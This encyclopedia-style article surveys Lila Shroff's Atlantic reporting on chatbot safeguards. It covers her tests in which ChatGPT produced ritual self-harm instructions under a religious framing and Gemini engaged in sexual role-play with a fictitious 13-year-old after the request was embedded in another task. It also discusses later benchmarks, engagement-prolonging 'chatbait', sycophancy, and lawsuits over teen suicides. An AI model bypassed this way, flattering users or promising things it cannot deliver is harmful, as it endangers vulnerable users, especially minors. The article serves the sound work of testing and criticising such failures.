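# Lila Shroff's reporting on AI chatbots and AI companies for The Atlantic

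## Who Lila Shroff is and what her reporting covers

Lila Shroff is a journalist who writes about artificial intelligence for the American magazine The Atlantic. She became known in debates about AI safety for two reports from July 2025. For one, she and colleagues got OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to give instructions for ritual self-harm. For the other, she posed as a 13-year-old and drew Google's chatbot, Gemini, into sexual role-play. Both reports concern safeguards, the training, written rules and filters meant to stop a chatbot from producing harmful answers. Her work matters because she tests these safeguards in products the public already uses. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by February 2026, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?* With that many users, a failure that affects one person in a million each week affects 900 people.

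### Career

Shroff studied symbolic systems, which combines computer science with linguistics, philosophy and psychology, at Stanford University. She and another undergraduate, Isabelle Levent, ran a student group called "Creative Expression in an AI Age" at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. Shroff wrote fiction and Levent made films, and they wanted to hear what people elsewhere at Stanford thought about AI and creative work.

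In 2023, Shroff joined the first editorial board of Reboot, a publication by and for technologists. At the time, she was also a policy fellow at Credo AI, an AI governance company, and one of the first students in a Stanford fellowship on technology ethics and policy. She told Reboot's readers that she hoped to cover arts, media and policy. She singled out for praise Vauhini Vara, a novelist and technology journalist who uses her fiction skills in her journalism and her reporting skills in her fiction. Shroff's own articles have some of the same mixture. The Gemini report includes a named character, dialogue and a closing scene, and makes its argument between them.

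She left the board the next year to pursue other projects, as Reboot (2024) announced. By October 2024 she was an assistant editor on The Atlantic's Science, Technology & Health team. In the 2025 podcast episode *The Atlantic’s Lila Shroff on the Gen Z lifestyle subsidy*, host Cory Corrine gave her the same title and described her beat as technology, science, health and culture.

### Her articles since 2024

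One of Shroff's early AI articles for The Atlantic, "Shh, ChatGPT. That's a Secret", appeared by the start of October 2024. It covers what people confide to chatbots and what companies could do with the transcripts. USC ICT's *Jonathan Gratch Quoted in The Atlantic on ChatGPT* (2024) reproduces the central passages. Gratch, a computer scientist and psychologist at the University of Southern California, told Shroff that people practice "impression management" with one another, adjusting their behavior to hide weaknesses. They do this less with a machine because they do not feel judged by it. A chatbot company may therefore hold more candid information about its users than they would give to an acquaintance.

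Shroff then asks what that material is worth. Gratch doubted that companies had worked out how to mine it, but expected that they would, since they already have the data on their servers. For a large company, even a one percent change in people's willingness to click on an ad means a lot of money. Persuasion is the more worrying possibility. OpenAI had tested whether its newest models could manipulate an older one, GPT-4o, into making a payment in a simulated game, and one of them succeeded more than a quarter of the time before safety measures were applied. Shroff reasoned that models able to sway GPT-4o might also sway people, and that a company seeking advertising revenue could encourage a chatbot to use private information manipulatively.

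That last step is the weakest in the argument. A trick that works on a language model like GPT-4o in a game may fail on a person with real money at stake. The model was also tested before OpenAI had added its protections. Shroff wrote "might" and "could", and the passage is best read as a warning about incentives. The point about disclosure is stronger because it depends only on the observation that people are less guarded with a machine.

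In 2025 she turned to how AI companies win and keep users. She called the free or cheap premium subscriptions they offer students the "Gen Z lifestyle subsidy." In July The Atlantic published the ChatGPT investigation and *Sexting with Gemini* (2025). In September she wrote about chatbait, her word for the offers, questions and unprompted messages that a chatbot uses to prolong a conversation. NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers* featured the article. Other pieces cover AI in schools, people who consult AI about nearly everything (a colleague jokingly called them LLeMmings), and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, such as writing software or sending email.

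### How a chatbot works, and why safeguards fail

ChatGPT and Gemini each run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. During training, the program receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the word that actually followed slightly more probable. The procedure repeats this an enormous number of times. When a user types a message, the program computes probabilities for the first word of a reply, picks a word with some randomness, adds it to the text, and does the same for the next word.

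Two consequences matter for Shroff's reporting: the same message can get different replies on different occasions, and a likely reply may not be true. The Atlantic's *You Should Ask a Chatbot to Make You a Drink* says ChatGPT "may have read the encyclopedia, but it is not itself an encyclopedia." Shroff's own example is that Google's AI search summaries suggested using non-toxic glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Adults laughed at it, but she points out that a kindergartner might not see the joke.

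After only this training, a model would continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one, so companies add safeguards. They train it further on examples of good answers and on people's choices of the better reply in a pair. This makes the preferred kind of reply more likely, which for a dangerous request is a refusal. Companies also write standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and an account registered to a teenager can get stricter ones. They may also run separate filters that scan messages and replies and block some of them.

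A refusal learned this way is vulnerable because it is only a likely continuation. A blunt request for sexual talk closely resembles the training examples that were followed by refusals, so the model will very probably refuse. The same content inside another task, such as summarizing a story, resembles thousands of ordinary requests that were followed by help. Gemini's behavior in Shroff's test fits this pattern. It refused her opening request but engaged in full role-play after she asked it to summarize a passage of erotica. Earlier turns also matter because the model computes each new word from the whole conversation so far, so several explicit replies make another one more likely.

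A filter strict enough to catch every disguised request for harmful content would also block a student's question about a novel or a teenager's question about sexual health, so companies have to choose how many harmless requests to block in order to stop harmful ones. Shroff acknowledges part of this difficulty. She writes that people use chatbots in so many ways that designers can hardly anticipate every misuse, and that the training text often includes some of the less savory parts of the internet.

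The same process also produces another fault, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with the user even when this sacrifices truth or the user's interest. If the people who compare replies tend to prefer pleasant ones, further training makes pleasant replies more likely, whether or not they are correct. The chatbot may then praise a user's poor business plan for its boldness. No filter would stop that reply, because it looks harmless by itself and any harm would come from what the user does next.

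### Her method and what it can establish

Shroff usually starts by using the product herself. For the Gemini article, she opened an account for a fictitious girl called Jane. For the chatbait article, she clicked through the profiles of 20 AI characters on Instagram, and every one of them messaged her first. She also interviews researchers, including some who see promise in the technology. Ying Xu, a Harvard professor who studies AI for children and families, told her that Google's effort to design something suited to children's ages was a marker of progress, though the long-term effects were uncertain. Naomi Aguiar of Oregon State University saw "incredible ways" in which children could benefit but feared that companies were not pursuing them. Shroff asks the company for comment, prints its answer, and disputes it in the article if she finds it inadequate. She then states her own conclusion.

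Shroff's work is reported commentary, and some of its claims are better supported than others. In the Gemini article, she writes that companies do not set out to hurt children, but that "the market rewards speed of release more than child safety." Her conversations with the chatbot show that a safeguard failed on certain days for a certain account, but they cannot establish this claim about the market. It is her explanation of the failure, and a reader could accept the transcripts but prefer another explanation, such as that the technical problem is hard.

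Shroff does what a curious teenager might do when she tests a chatbot. She tries something, sees what comes back, and adapts. A journalist's own trial of a product, here called a reporter's test, is a good way to find gaps in safeguards. It can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. To measure that in a controlled study, researchers would fix a list of messages in advance, send each one many times, count every reply including the dull ones, and run the same list on a second system or an adult account for comparison.

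Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a certain message once in a hundred independent tries. A reporter who sends the message ten times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure, and one who sends it fifty times has about a 39 percent chance, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. The same applies to retesting after a company announces a fix. If the chatbot still failed one time in ten, it would refuse three times in a row 73 percent of the time.

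Google's policy, as Shroff reports it, is that Gemini should not generate erotic content for any user, and the teenagers' version had extra protections. Because the rule has no exceptions, a single transcript is enough to show that Gemini can break it. The frequency of failures matters only for judging how many children are at risk. Her tests are also more telling than a laboratory attack because, apart from the borrowed passage of erotica, her messages to Gemini were short and informal and took no technical skill to write.

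### The Atlantic's agreement with OpenAI

The Atlantic has a business relationship with OpenAI, one of the companies Shroff covers. In 2024 Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, signed a deal that allows OpenAI to use the magazine's archives as training data. Thompson told The Verge in *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024) that AI was coming quickly and the magazine wanted to be part of the transition. Shroff's articles disclose the relationship. The Gemini piece does so in a single bracketed sentence where she lists OpenAI among the companies competing for young users.

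The magazine published the very unflattering ChatGPT investigation despite the risk that such a deal would soften its coverage of OpenAI. The deal could also lead the magazine to be harder on OpenAI's rivals, including Google. The Gemini article offers some reassurance about this, because Shroff also reports in it that the news site TechCrunch had got erotic content out of ChatGPT accounts registered to minors. But published articles are limited evidence of independence, since readers can't see a story that nobody pursued or a sentence that an editor cut. Readers know from the disclosure that a conflict of interest exists, but they still have to judge each article on the evidence in it.

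## Two tests of chatbot safeguards in July 2025

The Atlantic published Shroff's report on Gemini on July 14, 2025, and her report on ChatGPT ten days later. In each, she tested whether the chatbot followed its company's written policy. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm," and under Google's, Gemini must not produce erotic content for anyone. Both chatbots refused when Shroff asked directly for the forbidden material but produced it when she approached the subject another way.

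### The ChatGPT report

The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) began with a tip from a reader who does not work in the technology industry. He had been watching a show that mentioned Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, and asked ChatGPT for cultural background. He ended up with a ritual offering. Alarmed, he contacted the magazine, which withheld his name because he feared professional consequences.

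Shroff and two colleagues then tried it in separate chats, using both free and paid versions of ChatGPT. All three opened with innocuous questions about demons and devils, and their conversations were very similar. On Tuesday, July 22, Shroff asked for help with an offering to Molech. ChatGPT suggested harmless objects and her own blood. She wrote that she wanted to make a blood offering, and it gave her specific instructions for injuring herself. When she said she was a little nervous, it gave her a calming exercise and encouraged her. When a colleague also admitted to being nervous, it praised the colleague for taking the practice seriously.

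In other conversations, ChatGPT described several kinds of ritual self-injury and attached safety warnings to some of the advice. When one colleague asked whether a person can honorably end someone else's life, it replied, "Sometimes, yes. Sometimes, no," citing ancient sacrifices, and gave advice on how to behave while killing someone. It also wrote an invocation to the devil, explained how to sacrifice large animals, and laid out a program of fasting and ceremony lasting several days.

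ChatGPT also kept offering more, such as a longer script or a printable document, and gave the exact phrase the user should type to receive it. When a colleague of Shroff's said it would make a good cult leader, it offered another ritual, meant to keep the user from blindly following any voice, including its own. Shroff infers that the program prioritizes keeping people in conversation above everything else, a claim she developed that September in her article on chatbait.

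The article's most informative result is that ChatGPT gave Shroff information about a crisis hotline when she asked outright for instructions for hurting herself. This works as a small controlled comparison, since the tester and the danger stayed the same while the framing changed. OpenAI had evidently built a safeguard for self-harm, but it did not take effect when the self-harm was presented as part of a religious rite.

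Shroff sent OpenAI portions of the conversations and asked for an interview. The company declined, but a representative told The Atlantic that OpenAI was "addressing the issue," according to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT will tell you how to harm yourself in offering to Moloch* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article. Neither article gives details of a fix.

Accounts of bloody rituals are already easy to find online, but Shroff also argues that getting them from a chatbot is different. On Wikipedia or YouTube, she says, readers can see what kind of site the material comes from, and other people can flag it for removal. A chatbot conversation is private, and "a user can spiral in isolation." Her point about removal seems right, because a moderator can delete a harmful video once for everybody, while ChatGPT writes each reply separately and only OpenAI can see a pattern. Her point about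 context is weaker, because many harmful forums on the open web don't warn newcomers either.

### The Gemini report

Shroff tested Gemini in the spring. In May 2025, Google began rolling out a version for children under 13, becoming the first major company to offer a chatbot specifically for children. In a letter to Google's chief executive, *Suspending Gemini Rollout Due to the AI Chatbot's Unaddressed, Significant Risks* (2025), the privacy organization EPIC urged the company to reverse that decision. Shroff could not get access to the new version, so she tested the one for teenagers.

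Google automatically placed Shroff's invented 13-year-old, Jane, in the teen version of Gemini. The chatbot refused Shroff's opening request, then partly complied when she reworded it. The next day she put the request inside another task, and Gemini engaged in full sexual role-play. Its own replies introduced themes of restraint and control. Shroff then asked it to play out a rape, and it did.

A Google spokesperson told Shroff that the exchanges were "far from typical interactions with Gemini" and had required specific techniques and multiple attempts. Shroff answered that her techniques were neither technical nor advanced. Both accounts can be true, since she needed several attempts over two days, but a 13-year-old could have made them in an afternoon. Google's conversation logs could show how common such exchanges are, but Shroff reports no figure from the company.

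Google added protections after Shroff shared her findings. A couple of weeks later she tried again as Jane and then from a new account, also for a 13-year-old, and Gemini refused each time. Those few refusals suggest that Google had blocked the approach she used, but they are little evidence about whether other approaches would work.

In the Atlantic article, Shroff also makes a case for letting children use chatbots: young children ask many questions, the web is mostly text written for adults, and a chatbot can answer aloud, at the child's level, before the child can read. A voice-based chatbot might also replace some passive video watching, and researchers have found that AI characters can help children learn. The academics Ying Xu and Naomi Aguiar both gave this case qualified support. Lauren Girouard-Hallam, a developmental psychologist at the University of Michigan, told Shroff that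 children under seven sometimes regard smart speakers as friends "that they can share secrets with." Building on this, Shroff speculates about a companion that starts as a cartoon dog, changes character as the child grows, and remembers everything the child ever told it.

She also uses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as an example of the industry's promises. He testified before Congress in the week of her Gemini tests. When a senator asked whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children, Altman answered, "Not particularly," and promised that this time would be different. In written testimony he recalled getting an early Macintosh at eight and predicted that AI would play "a similarly formative role" for children, including his own. Shroff reads this as a hint that OpenAI may follow Google into products for young people, and she ends by suggesting that executives'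 promises of safety may turn out to be fictions. The contrast with Jane's transcript is effective, but it compares a promise from OpenAI's chief executive with the behavior of a Google chatbot.

Shroff's evidence that the problem extended beyond Google connects the two tests. She cites TechCrunch's test of ChatGPT and a Wall Street Journal finding that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta told her it had taken measures against people who "want to spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases."

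### Why the safeguards failed

Shroff suggests that ChatGPT wrote the rituals because its training text presumably included material about demonic self-mutilation. That explains how the model was able to write them, but not why it did so despite OpenAI's policy, since a model trained on the same text produced the hotline message. It is unclear why ChatGPT responded differently when the self-harm had a religious purpose.

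Later research partly answers this. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, and for some models they examined the reasoning text produced before each reply. When a teenager's opening message contained a warning sign, the reasoning almost always mentioned it, but in 30 percent of cases it did not connect the sign to any risk. These models are newer than the ones Shroff used, and saved reasoning may be incomplete. Still, ChatGPT's behavior in the Molech conversations looks like the same fault, because the warning signs were in the text and the model did not treat them as a danger.

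Another of her explanations is that companies can't foresee all the ways people use chatbots. This is plausible for Molech but much less so for Gemini, because a teenager asking a chatbot for sexual talk must be among the first misuses anyone would think of. Google already had a rule against it but had difficulty enforcing it.

Shroff also claims that the market rewards fast releases more than child safety. In the ChatGPT article she supports a similar view with a post by Altman about ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can buy groceries or book a hotel. Altman warned that criminals might trick such agents into giving away personal information, but thought it important "to begin learning from contact with reality." Shroff takes this to mean that people will discover the product's dangers by getting hurt. Her reading is harsher than what Altman wrote. He was discussing scams rather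 than self-harm, and a company that releases a product in stages, with warnings, can find many faults before they injure anyone. But she is right that users are the ones harmed when a company misses a fault. In both of her tests an outsider found the failure in a product already on sale, and Google added its protections only after she reported it.

Comparisons between companies somewhat weaken the market explanation. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* presents results from KORA, a benchmark on which a higher score means safer handling of children. Anthropic's models had a median score of 75 percent, OpenAI's 55 percent and Mistral's 13 percent. The three companies compete in much the same market, so competition alone cannot explain the gap, and the companies' own choices must matter a good deal.

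Other results from KORA support Shroff. Every model scored higher, by 26 points on average, when the researchers told it that it was talking to a child. Adding such an instruction costs a company almost nothing, so a good part of the shortfall was not a hard technical problem. Newer models were also not reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, scored lower than its GPT-5.2. This is roughly what one would expect if companies decide on releases mainly for reasons other than safety.

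### How far the two tests reach

The reporters steered the chatbots to a degree, which is an obvious objection to the tests. Shroff asked for an offering and then said she wanted it to involve blood, and a colleague raised the subject of killing. With Gemini, Shroff herself asked for the most violent scene. An ordinary user curious about Canaanite religion would probably have stopped much earlier.

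But ChatGPT put blood on the list before Shroff asked for it, and it proposed many of the later rites unprompted. The tipster was not testing the chatbot and still saw enough to be alarmed. OpenAI's rule also makes no exception for users who ask for help with self-harm, since they are the people it is meant to protect. The objection is a good reason to doubt that many users see such replies, but it does little to show that the safeguard worked.

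The articles give almost no evidence of how often the failure occurs. Shroff writes that very few ChatGPT queries are likely to lead so easily to calls for self-harm, but she does not say how many conversations stayed harmless. If three people each have a single conversation and all three see the failure, a failure rate below about 37 percent is hard to believe, because it would produce that result less than one time in 20. But The Atlantic's testers could try as often as they liked, so readers cannot infer even this rough minimum. Shroff also prints excerpts instead of full transcripts, which hides how many messages separated the innocent opening from the harmful answer. Nobody put the Molech questions to a rival chatbot, so the article does not show whether ChatGPT was worse than its competitors.

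Later press coverage did not fill these gaps. Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Encouraging Bloody Ritual for Molech, Demon of Child Sacrifice* relied on Shroff's account, stressed how little effort it took to make the chatbot fail, and linked the failure to sycophancy. Greyman-Kennard's *ChatGPT gave instructions for devil worship, self-harm, and murder* covered the story for The Jerusalem Post. Mashable's writer admitted they had not tried to replicate the result.

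The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures by AI systems, includes both tests. *ChatGPT Reportedly Generated Ritual Scripts Containing Instructions for Self-Harm and Symbolic Violence* is incident 1149, and *Google Gemini Reportedly Generates Sexual Role-Play for Account Registered as Minor* is incident 1157. Incident 1149 is based only on Shroff's own report. Incident 1157 dates Google's new protections to after the article's publication, but Shroff describes them and her retests in the article itself. The entries list ChatGPT users and minors as the parties allegedly harmed, but neither test injured anyone and Jane did not exist, so they are better treated in incident counts as demonstrated safeguard failures with no known victim.

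### Later tests of the same safeguards

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested the teen version of Gemini within months of Shroff. Its *Gemini with Teen Protections* (2025) rated that version "High" risk in September, but Gemini consistently refused when testers tried to draw it into sexual and other role-play. These refusals are better evidence than Shroff's own retests that Google had fixed the fault she found.

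The testers found other faults instead. Across 13 mental-health topics, Gemini responded well to short, obvious statements of distress but missed the same symptoms when they emerged over a longer conversation. In one exchange, it told a tester that a belief sounded like a delusion, then apologized when the tester insisted that nothing was wrong. Common Sense Media also found that Gemini, without being tricked, shared information about dangerous household substances after a user had mentioned self-harm in the same chat. In *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025), Common Sense Media gave the same rating to the under-13 version, which Shroff could not try.

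The closest thing to a 2025 failure rate for ChatGPT comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers got harmful content from more than half of 1,200 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and disordered eating, according to The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help*. ChatGPT has since improved at refusing outright. In October 2026, *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported on a new test of more than 4,000 prompts by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. ChatGPT generally did not give teenage accounts instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and generally refused sexual role-play.

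Chatbots still have trouble with disguised and indirect risk, as in the Molech conversations. In May 2026 the company Mpathic tested six leading models in 300 role plays about suicide, designed by 50 clinicians. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models handled explicit risk fairly well but struggled with subtler signs. Mpathic sells advice to the leading AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems.

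apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* comes closer still to what Shroff saw. Its researchers ran 1,380 scenarios on 18 models and found that failures seldom began with an unsafe first reply. The models started out cautious and gradually adopted the young person's way of framing the problem. Self-injury without suicidal intent was the hardest category, and questions asked out of apparent curiosity stayed difficult even when the model knew it was talking to a child. A curious question about Molech that slides into ritual self-harm has both features.

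*SAFE-Teen* has the most detailed figures. Mock and colleagues had clinicians write 106 scenarios, used one language model to play the teenager and another to grade the replies, and collected 32,555 conversations. They ran each scenario with and without an instruction that the user was between 13 and 17 and needed special care.

| What the chatbot got wrong | Failure rate without the instruction | Failure rate with it |
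|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The instruction worked well against behavior it named but did not improve responses to indirect suicide risk. Failures to respond properly to self-harm also stayed close to 75 percent. Without the instruction, failure rates varied widely between chatbots, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failing 14 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.4 percent.

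These rates are probably worse than what a teenager would typically experience. The researchers ran several versions of each scenario, in which the teenager might accept help or push back, and counted a criterion as failed if the chatbot failed it in any version. No real teenagers took part. The researchers also used the models through the interface for software developers, so they did not test Google's and OpenAI's teen products, which may have their own private instructions and filters. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than either column alone because both used the same scenarios and grading.

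### What Google and OpenAI have changed

Google's only documented response to Shroff was to add protections in 2025. Since then, it has mostly made Gemini more widely available. Torney explains in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that Google turned the chatbot on by default for many school accounts in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute, where Torney works, had rated the school version "High Risk" in January 2026, partly because it missed signs of psychosis and mania.

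OpenAI has changed more. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls that let a parent link to a teenager's account and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. In January 2026 it said it would estimate users' ages from their behavior and give those who seemed to be under 18 a more restricted version. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) combined these measures with study features and stronger protections. Its rules for users under 18 now ban first-person sexual or violent role-play even when it is not graphic.

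The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* gave ChatGPT's teen mode its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk." The testers ran their prompts shortly before the August launch and again afterward. ChatGPT failed to refer the teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the conversations where the testers judged that it should have. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes testers posing as teenagers, much as Shroff had, for up to an hour. The institute takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it rates, but says it has full editorial independence.

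OpenAI disputes the findings and told Fried that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute did receive alerts from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and it suspects that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of a message. Older accounts would also have finished linking, so the result fits both explanations. A tester could distinguish between them by linking an account, leaving it unused for a few days, and then sending one severe message. On crisis referrals, OpenAI pointed to data showing that it now displays hotline information to minors more often. That may well be true, but it does not address the share of warranted referrals that ChatGPT missed. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that OpenAI also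 released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT that autumn.

Nearly all of these measures depend on OpenAI knowing or guessing that the user is under 18. Shroff and her colleagues got the Molech rituals from free and paid versions of ChatGPT, and her article mentions no teenage accounts in that test. An adult who asked the same questions today would have to rely on ChatGPT's general safeguards. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested several chatbots in conversations with simulated users in crisis. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, asked about suicidal intent in its first reply, but its rate of high-intensity harm was between 10 and 23 percent.

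## How chatbots keep people talking, and people who depend on them

In the Molech conversations, ChatGPT kept offering another ritual. Shroff found the same pattern in ordinary conversations and wrote about it in "Chatbait Is Taking Over the Internet", which The Atlantic published in September 2025.

### What the chatbait article found

Shroff asked ChatGPT about a headache. It gave her some advice, then offered a faster remedy, and as she kept accepting its offers, it promised quicker and quicker cures. ChatGPT could apparently have put the quickest remedy in its first answer, so the exchange resembles a clickbait headline, which holds back a detail to get people to click.

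The AI characters on Instagram started conversations themselves. All 20 profiles in a reporter's test sent the first message, which is a strong result for that kind of test. If only 86 percent of such characters messaged first, all 20 would do so less than one time in 20.

Shroff also compared ChatGPT, her main example, with Gemini and with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. A few conversations aren't enough to rank three products that their makers revise every few months. Her better evidence comes from OpenAI's public archive of answers that its older and newer models gave to the same prompts. She used it to show that ending replies with offers and questions is fairly recent. Shroff could not have provoked this behavior, because OpenAI chose the prompts, though it was trying to show off its progress.

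Shroff grants that a follow-up offer can be useful, since someone who asks for a recipe may well want a shopping list. But ChatGPT offered to make her a link to a playlist, and when she accepted, it could not make one.

### Her argument about motive

Shroff argues that companies benefit from long conversations, which give them more text for training later models and more personal information for tailoring the product to the user. People who have told one chatbot a lot about themselves also have a reason to stay with it, because they would have to repeat everything to a rival. She concludes that chatbait serves the company at least as much as the user.

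The point about loyalty is the most convincing of these. The general claim that longer conversations are better for the company is weak, because the company pays for the computing power used in every reply. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee who sends twice as many messages costs more to serve and brings in no extra money. Advertising changes that calculation, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026.

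OpenAI replied that its goal "isn't to hold your attention." The company had taken this position in August 2025, when it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It said then that it measured success by return visits rather than session length, 9to5Mac reported. This addresses the criticism about long conversations, but OpenAI still counts return visits as success, and a chatbot that ends each reply with an appealing offer could increase those too.

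Meta, which owns Instagram, has defended its follow-up messages by saying that a character sends them only to someone who has sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days, and stops if that person does not answer. These limits seem reasonable, but they do not cover the greetings Shroff received after only opening the profiles.

### Plan or by-product

A company can profit from chatbait even if nobody planned it. Training on people's preferences, which can produce sycophancy, could also produce chatbait, because a person comparing two replies may prefer the one that ends with a helpful-sounding offer. ChatGPT's offer of a playlist link fits this explanation well, because someone rating a single reply sees the offer but never finds out that ChatGPT can't carry it out. A team designing for loyalty would have little reason to promise something the product couldn't do.

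OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an update to its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew in April 2025 because the new version flattered people so heavily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had told the company that the model felt slightly off, but it released the update because trials with users had gone well.

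The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill gave a less innocent account on an Atlantic podcast, where she discussed how OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to be more engaging and more sycophantic while competing for daily active users. Both accounts can be true, because managers who choose between versions of a model by how many people come back can end up with a flattering one even if engineers never asked for flattery.

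Experiments suggest that flattery brings people back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants who got flattering replies rated them as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training for approval and training for return visits therefore push a chatbot in much the same direction, and people can rarely tell from its behavior alone which of them a company had in mind.

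However, a chatbot can become less sycophantic without producing less chatbait. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies on its own test had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. In her article the next month, Shroff mainly criticized chatbots' unnecessary offers. OpenAI had measured flattery and trained against it, so it could presumably have done the same with these offers if it had made reducing them a priority.

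Shroff's argument is strongest for Meta's Instagram characters, because there is direct evidence of motive. In July 2025, Business Insider obtained documents from a contractor that was helping to train Meta's characters to message people unprompted. One stated aim was to improve "re-engagement and user retention." OpenAI tracks whether people return to ChatGPT, and its training has favored replies that make them want to, but no public document shows that anyone ordered the offers for that purpose.

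Product changes since then do little to settle the question. Anthropic now lets Claude's users set quiet hours and schedule break reminders, and it sometimes prompts them to ask whether they use Claude too much. 9to5Mac noted the irony that Anthropic suggests talking such worries through with Claude. Break reminders are weak evidence about motive because a user who takes a break and comes back the next day still adds a return visit. OpenAI could provide better evidence by removing the closing offers for a random group of users and publishing whether those people got less done or merely came back less often.

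### Delusions and the Raine lawsuit

For most people, a chatbot's unnecessary offer wastes a minute. Shroff is more concerned about people who are losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide, because a chatbot that prolongs any conversation will prolong theirs too.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans. The figures don't measure how many of these users ChatGPT made worse, and some would have been ill without it.

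*The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, by Shroff's colleague Matteo Wong, cites a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours. The number suggests that nothing in the product interrupted the exchange, whereas a friend would have stopped replying to sleep. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT prolonged the episode, since a manic person may write at that rate to anyone who replies.

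Shroff also connects chatbait to the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Strict liability would make OpenAI answerable for a defective product even if it had been careful.

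The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but no one acted on the flags, and that the company removed safeguards to increase engagement. The allegation about engagement matches Shroff's argument about motive. If the case goes far enough, OpenAI's internal documents may show whether that allegation is true.

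OpenAI called the death devastating and denied responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he got around its warnings by saying he was building a character. The hotline messages are a weaker defense than they look, because a safeguard that gives out a phone number and then lets the same conversation continue may do little for someone who has already ignored the number many times. His earlier history is a bigger problem for his parents, who have to show that ChatGPT made a difference. The flattering GPT-4o update can't explain his conversations, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died.

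No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 similar cases be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In coordinated cases, one judge handles the shared questions of evidence and law. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported, and warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate.

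By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes the main legal dispute as whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families say the company's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects.

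One of the newer cases resembles what Shroff described. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. The suit alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, brought up existential ideas unprompted and produced dark statements designed to deepen his engagement. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. A transcript can establish that count, but the family still has to prove that OpenAI intended to deepen his engagement this way.

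On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, in separate but coordinated lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

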